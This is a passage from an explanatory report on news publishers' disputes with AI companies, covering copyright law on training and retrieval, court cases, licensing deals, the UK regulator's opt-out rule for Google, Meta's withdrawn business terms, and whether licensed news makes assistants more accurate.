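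The cost of reporting depends on how much detail publishers want. In OpenAttribution's example of 30 fetched articles, one answer would produce 33 records before any citations. A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would have to send 3.3 billion records, each only a few lines of text. Online advertising systems already handle billions of events a day. Daily totals would cost much less than SPUR's real-time records and would probably be enough to set a price. A publisher would need individual records mainly for audits, or to find out quickly that an assistant was still using an uncorrected article.

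Users might object that publishers could learn what they ask. OpenAttribution's *Service privacy policy* says the records exist to track content, not people, and the format discourages personal data. A record that shows only which article an assistant used is fairly harmless.

Clicks are more sensitive because OpenAttribution's system lets an assistant add a code to a link, which the site that receives the visitor can use to look up the other articles the assistant consulted in the same session. If the visitor has logged in, the site could attach that record to a name. Someone who had asked about a medical condition or a political party might not want that. The lookup is off by default, and both the AI company and the outlet whose articles the assistant cited have to turn it on. The system does not require the user to do the same, though OpenAttribution's separate rules for shopping links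 do mention consent.

### Tracing an answer back to training

A company can keep a record of the articles its assistant retrieves for an answer, but training leaves no record of which articles influenced that answer. Researchers can estimate how much a training text influenced an answer, but the estimates are rough and, for large models, take a lot of computation. So a company could truthfully say that it doesn't know which article its model learned the death toll from. SPUR's five events therefore describe what happens when an assistant answers a question, not how much a publisher's old articles contributed to what the model learned in training.

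Publishers can reply that they don't need to trace every answer. A developer can check its records to find out whether an article was in the training data, even if nobody can measure the article's influence. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes the training data for its OLMo models, has shown that a developer can make such data searchable. In 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and the training text within seconds. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that page, and the tool misses anything the model has reworded. But such a tool would let a publisher check whether its articles were in the training data.

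## Whether news may be used only with consent, and what has moved AI companies

Under "No consent – no content", publishers would have more rights than the law gives them in most countries. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so an assistant may repeat the death toll from a broadcaster's report, just as a newspaper may.

But a journalist gets the figure by reading the report, while an AI system has to copy the report first. Copyright gives owners control over copying, so a publisher may have a claim even when the user sees only the death toll. Most of the legal dispute is about whether an exception allows that copy.

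American law has sometimes protected fresh news itself. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled that the International News Service couldn't take the Associated Press's reports and sell them to its own newspapers. Publishers now make a similar complaint, but later courts have narrowed the ruling so far that plaintiffs seldom win by relying on it.

### What the law allows

When an AI company trains a model, it copies millions of articles, and no single one matters much to the result. When an assistant retrieves news, it copies a particular article, perhaps minutes after publication, because that article answers the user's question. The summary it writes may contain only facts, or may follow the article so closely that the summary itself infringes copyright.

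A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy works they have lawful access to for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. Text and data mining means analysing text automatically to find patterns and other information. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. If a small newspaper never posts an opt-out, its articles are open to mining by default, whereas the campaign's rule would treat its silence as a refusal.

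An opt-out also has to be in a form that software can understand. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled that a ban on automated copying, written in ordinary English in the terms of a photo agency's website, was not sufficient. Software couldn't have understood the ban in 2021, when the copying took place.

Lawmakers wrote the EU exception for text and data mining three years before ChatGPT came out, and it's unclear whether looking up one article to answer one question counts as mining. European press publishers have a separate right over the online use of their articles for two years after publication. That right doesn't cover links, very short extracts or bare facts.

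The United States has no special rule for AI. Judges decide case by case whether copying is "fair use", by considering its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. A use that turns the work into something different has a better chance of qualifying. The Star reports that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have told the US Copyright Office that training meets this test. In a May 2025 report, the Office concluded that some training would and some wouldn't. It was more doubtful about retrieval, and gave summaries of news articles as an example of a use less likely to qualify.

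Britain's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's, but musicians, writers and publishers objected, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option. Commercial training in Britain therefore still needs permission.

A company can avoid this rule, which sounds like the campaign's, by training its models abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but had to drop its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model wasn't an "infringing copy", because it didn't store Getty's pictures.

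| | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Allowed unless the publisher has opted out | Depends on fair use | Commercial training in Britain needs permission |
| Retrieval | Unclear whether the mining exception applies | Depends on fair use, with a weaker case than for training | No specific exception |
| Summaries | Facts are free, but close copying of the wording may infringe | The same | The same |

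Publishers' legal position is therefore probably stronger on retrieval than on training. Retrieval is also where the campaign's complaints about accuracy mostly arise.

### What courts have decided

The best-known American rulings on AI training concern books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. News publishers would struggle to win a similar settlement, because crawlers mostly collect pages that anyone can open.

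Another ruling from the same week may help publishers more, even though Meta won. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against the group of writers suing the company only because they hadn't produced evidence that AI-generated books would hurt sales of their own. He thought training without permission would often be illegal. A publisher with good evidence of lost readers might win a similar case.

In February 2025 another judge had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool. The defence was harder to make because the two companies sold much the same product. Ross appealed.

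In the news cases, judges have let publishers' main claims go ahead. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 it got past their attempts to have most of the case dismissed. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, got past the same stage against Perplexity in August 2025. The *Times* also sued Perplexity in December 2025.

A case against the AI company Cohere deals most directly with summaries. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss a group of publishers' claim that Cohere's summaries of their articles infringed copyright even where they didn't copy the articles word for word. At this stage a judge assumes the publishers' account of the facts is true, so none of these news rulings decided whether the AI companies had broken the law.

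European courts have also started to rule on what models store. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in nine German songs, because its models had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this. However, a model is much less likely to memorise an ordinary news report than song lyrics that appear on thousands of websites.

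A Hungarian case is closer to the campaign's subject. A publisher sued Google after a user asked its chatbot to summarise an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. In April 2025 the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such an answer infringes the press publishers' right, whether the mining exception covers the chatbot's training, and whether Google is responsible for what the chatbot writes. The Court's answers to such questions bind national courts throughout the EU.

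### Who gets paid

Lawsuits are slow, but the risk of losing one gives AI companies a reason to buy licences. They also want reliable access to fresh articles, which a court victory wouldn't give them. The table lists some of the larger news deals of 2025 and early 2026. The annual sums come from press reports.

| Publisher | AI company | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Google | January 2025 | Undisclosed |
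| *The Guardian* | OpenAI | February 2025 | Undisclosed |
| *The Washington Post* | OpenAI | April 2025 | Undisclosed |
| *The New York Times* | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Publishers in the Comet Plus programme | Perplexity | August 2025 | A shared pool of $42.5 million |
| CNN, Fox News, *Le Monde*, *USA Today* and others | Meta | December 2025 | Undisclosed |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year |

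These sums are large but wouldn't support a newsroom on their own. The *Times* had revenue of about $2.6 billion in 2024, and the Amazon deal is worth about 1 per cent of that.

Small and local outlets are largely missing from the table, as are most of the EBU's members. An AI company that has licensed content from two or three big news organisations in a country can answer most questions about national events, so it has little reason to pay a fourth. A local newspaper may be the only source on its town council, but few people outside the town ask about the council. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the American publisher People Inc. per use. This kind of payment should suit local papers better than a flat fee, but a paper that assistants rarely use would still earn very little.

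Signing a licence can also mean giving up the right to refuse. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that publishers with new Google deals can't opt out of AI indexing. A publisher may reasonably sell that right, but it will then have less to bargain with when the deal is renewed.

### Google and the cost of refusing

Copyright law can give a publisher the right to say no, but the right is of little use if exercising it hurts the publisher more than giving in. This has been publishers' main problem with Google, which uses the same crawler for its AI Overviews and ordinary search. Blocking the crawler would remove a publisher from search results altogether.

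Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in dealing with this. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets it impose special rules on the company. It proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026 and made it binding on 3 June in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

Google must let publishers keep their pages out of its AI features in search and out of its other AI products, such as the Gemini assistant. The controls must cover both training and grounding (using retrieved pages in answers). Google may not rank publishers' pages lower in ordinary search results for using these controls. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately. According to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December to comply, and another three months to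 add a control for individual pages.

Google began testing an opt-out switch on the day of the decision. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend the controls worldwide. A site that opts out gets no visits from AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI summaries in Google's Discover feed (InternetUA, *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google*, 2026).

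The CMA expects the rule to put news organisations "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". That depends on whether they can credibly threaten to opt out, and a publisher that opts out alone may gain almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 people search for a story, and 400 of them would click on a result if there were no Overview. If an Overview makes people 18 per cent less likely to click, as the AOP's research suggests, 328 will click and the publishers on the page will lose 72 visits between them. When one publisher opts out, Google can still write the Overview from the others' articles, so most of the 72 visits don't come back. The publisher also loses any visits it was getting from its link in the Overview. The 72 visits would return only if enough publishers opted out to make the Overview useless.

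So each publisher has a reason to wait for others to leave first. They could agree to leave together, but competitors who jointly refuse to deal with a customer risk breaking competition law themselves.

Many publishers seem to be waiting. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*, reported in November that some wanted to see how many visits the AI features were sending them before they changed anything. Google had to provide such figures by the December deadline, but it may combine those for AI Overviews and AI Mode, in which case a publisher won't be able to tell if it does well from one and badly from the other.

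Publishers had asked for a separate control for each AI feature. They also wanted the option to allow grounding, for example, while refusing training. The CMA replied that it had not, "at this stage", seen a convincing case for more detailed controls or data. It also did not include a duty to pay, though it promised further work if publishers need that work to get "a fair exchange of value".

The rule applies only to Google, not to ChatGPT, Copilot or Perplexity. It requires Google to explain how it approaches factuality and how publishers can report wrong or missing attribution, but it sets no accuracy target, so Google can comply even if its assistant gets the news wrong.

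The EU has moved more slowly. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025, partly because publishers could not keep their content out of them. By September 2026 the Commission was asking publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what commercial factors would influence their decision. The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission could still bring formal charges.

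The Commission did fine Google €460 million under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026 over its search service. But AI Overviews weren't part of that finding, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*.

### Meta's terms

In October 2026 Meta announced new commercial terms for businesses that use its services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Under these terms Meta could collect content from a business's own website, even if the business had never posted it on a Meta platform. A newspaper would have agreed to this by keeping its Facebook page, so Meta could obtain publishers' consent without giving them much choice.

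Meta said the terms concerned advertising and business products, not news scraping, according to EconoTimes' *Norwegian Publishers Ask Court to Pause Meta Terms Over AI Concerns* (2026). Publishers didn't believe it. Theo Bamber, chief executive of Britain's News Media Association, told Brooker (2026), in *Meta 'holding publishers over a barrel', says News Media Association chief*, that publishers were "shocked and disgusted". At least two local newspapers, one in Norway and one in Chicago, announced they were leaving Meta's platforms. Most publishers can't easily follow, because they would lose the audiences they have built there.

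Meta retreated within three weeks. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, gives most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 October | Nieman Lab reports on the terms, due to take effect on 30 October |
| 16 October | Meta removes the word "train" and limits its use of the content to "advertising and business products" |
| 23 October | Meta postpones the terms to 20 November |
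| 28 October | Meta promises to consult publishers first, and an Oslo court rules for Norwegian media companies |
| 30 October | The CMA opens an investigation |
| 5 November | Meta takes down the terms and postpones them indefinitely |

It's hard to say which kind of pressure worked. Meta made its first change a day after the press coverage, before any court or regulator had acted in public. But the CMA (2026) says Meta agreed to the first delay after "active engagement" with its officials. Ten Norwegian media organisations, including the publisher Schibsted and the public broadcaster NRK, had also gone to court. Mediebedriftene's *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026) announced their victory on the day Meta promised to consult. A Brazilian court also blocked the terms. In the United States, one Democratic and one Republican senator asked Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw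 them.

The retreat also left Meta's existing advertising terms in place. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, points out that these terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. A publisher that buys advertisements on Facebook may therefore have already given the permission that the industry was protesting against.

The CMA will examine the existing terms too. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* that the CMA will gather evidence until January 2027 and could fine Meta up to 10 per cent of its turnover. The CMA can't yet use the powers it used against Google, because it hasn't given Meta strategic market status. It must instead show that Meta dominates a market and has abused its position. In *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*,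 Meta told Stanciuc (2026) that it welcomed the chance to explain its approach.

### Persuasion and compulsion

The campaign itself has produced fewer visible results in its first year. It has plenty of support from the media. The North American Broadcasters Association, whose members include Fox, Paramount, NBC Universal and PBS, was one of its original endorsers, and the EBU has promoted it in the Eurovision News Spotlight podcast episode *Scraped and stripped*. But no AI company appears to have publicly accepted the five principles, and the EBU's talks with technology companies don't seem to have led to any announced agreement.

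In Geneva in July 2026, the EBU asked the United Nations' talks on governing AI to recognise public service media as a "trust anchor" in countries' AI policies, Advanced Television reports. This formal request was milder than the EBU's call for "enforceable accountability" might suggest. Recognition would benefit the EBU's own members, but it wouldn't make anyone ask for consent, pay for news or correct an answer. The talks also can't impose rules on companies.

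Google's behaviour suggests that the prospect of a binding rule is more effective. In March 2026, less than two months after the CMA proposed to require an opt-out for Google's AI search features, Google announced that it was developing one. In October, between the CMA's decision and the deadline for complying with it, Google added clearer links to its AI answers. It may have had its own reasons to improve the links, but publishers had long been asking for both changes.

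AI companies took some useful steps without a regulator requiring them. OpenAI and Anthropic let websites block the crawlers that collect their training data before the CMA acted against Google. They had less to lose than Google, since they didn't run a dominant search engine that publishers depended on. The licences are also voluntary agreements, though publishers signed some of them while other publishers were suing.

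A serious weakness of binding rules is that products change faster than regulators can act. The CMA took almost eight months from designating Google to making the rule, and Google then had another six to comply. Two weeks before the decision, Google announced that it was building AI further into its search engine, so the CMA already had to monitor a different product from the one it had consulted on. The rule also covers only one company, and only in one country unless that company chooses to apply it everywhere.

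The campaign's supporters may therefore have achieved more by persuading regulators than by persuading AI companies. The CMA's original proposal didn't let publishers keep their content out of fine-tuning, the training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks. The BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian*'s owner were among those who objected, and the CMA changed the rule. This was ordinary lobbying by individual organisations, and much of it would probably have happened without a campaign.

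### The case for and against a consent rule

Publishers argue that reporting is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. A newspaper may spend months on an investigation, and an assistant can summarise the main findings in a paragraph an hour after publication. If readers don't go on to read the article, the AI company benefits from work the newspaper paid for. The newspaper may then be unable to afford the next investigation, which would leave the assistant with nothing to summarise. The right to refuse would let publishers set a price before this happens.

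This argument is strongest for original reporting that nobody else has, and weaker for the many articles that repeat an agency report or another outlet's story. Newspapers have always taken facts from one another without asking, and the public has benefited. Publishers can reply that a rival newspaper employs reporters of its own, and that an assistant can take facts from every outlet at once.

AI companies reply that asking everyone for consent is impossible. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that it couldn't train today's leading models without copyrighted material. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey similarly argued in *Fair Learning* (2021) that training sets contain so many works by so many owners that a duty to license them all would amount to a ban. Amanda Levendowski, another legal scholar, warned in 2018 that copyright pushes developers towards legally safe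 text, which may be old or biased, and favours companies that already own a lot of data.

A permission rule might help big companies, as a rough calculation shows. WAN-IFRA's member associations represent 18,000 titles. If each negotiation cost an AI company $2,000 in staff and lawyers' time, negotiating with every title separately would cost $36 million, before any payment for articles. OpenAI or Google could afford this, but a start-up or a university probably couldn't.

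Publishers could bring the cost down with a collective licence, like those that let radio stations play almost any song for one fee. But a publisher that joined would no longer decide who uses its work. Most small newspapers would still benefit, since they need the money more than the power to refuse. A collective licence would fit the campaign's demand for "fair recognition" better than its slogan about consent.

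The CMA thinks its own rule will help smaller AI companies. Publishers gave Google their pages for search, and Google has been able to use them for AI too, while its rivals have had to negotiate or risk a lawsuit. Removing that advantage should make competition fairer. Lemley and Casey were considering a duty on everyone rather than a rule for one dominant company, so both arguments may be right. But the campaign wants its rule to apply to all AI companies, so it has to answer Lemley and Casey's objection.

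The other objection is that a permission rule would restrict access to facts. If an outlet has an exclusive story and refuses to let assistants use it, the assistants' users may not hear about it until somebody else reports it. The same is true of a paywall, and few people think newspapers should have to remove theirs. But a permission rule would have a broader effect on assistants, because the outlets most likely to refuse are those with something to sell. Propaganda sites want as many readers as possible and would gladly give permission. The rule could therefore make assistants' sources worse unless AI companies paid for good ones.

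### Whether licensed answers are more accurate

The campaign presents consent and accuracy as parts of the same cause, so its case would be stronger if assistants treated licensed news more carefully. One reason to expect this is that an AI company with a licence can get articles directly from the publisher, with dates, labels and corrections intact, instead of relying on what its crawler last collected. The Associated Press's deal with Google is for a feed of this kind. A contract can also set standards for quotations and links, and it gives the publisher someone to complain to.

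The best-known test found little sign that deals with publishers made chatbots' answers more accurate. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers, and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60 per cent of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allowed OpenAI's crawlers to access its site, and its owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI. But ChatGPT correctly identified only one of the ten *Chronicle* excerpts, and didn't link to that article.

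Finding the source of an excerpt is a different task from answering a question about the news, and the products have changed a lot since then. But the result agrees with the BBC's first test, in which the assistants misreported the BBC's articles even though they had permission to use its website.

Suzgun and colleagues' test of BBC stories gives weak evidence in the other direction. Claude and GPT-5, which almost never cited the BBC, got fewer questions right than Grok and the two Gemini models. Access to the original articles may explain some of the gap, but better search engines or better models may too. If access does explain it, the result supports access, which a company can have without a licence.

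Even if assistants were found to handle licensed outlets better, the licence might not be the reason. AI companies mostly sign deals with large, famous news organisations, whose stories many other websites repeat and link to. Even without a deal, an assistant would probably find those stories more easily, and credit them more often, than stories from smaller outlets.
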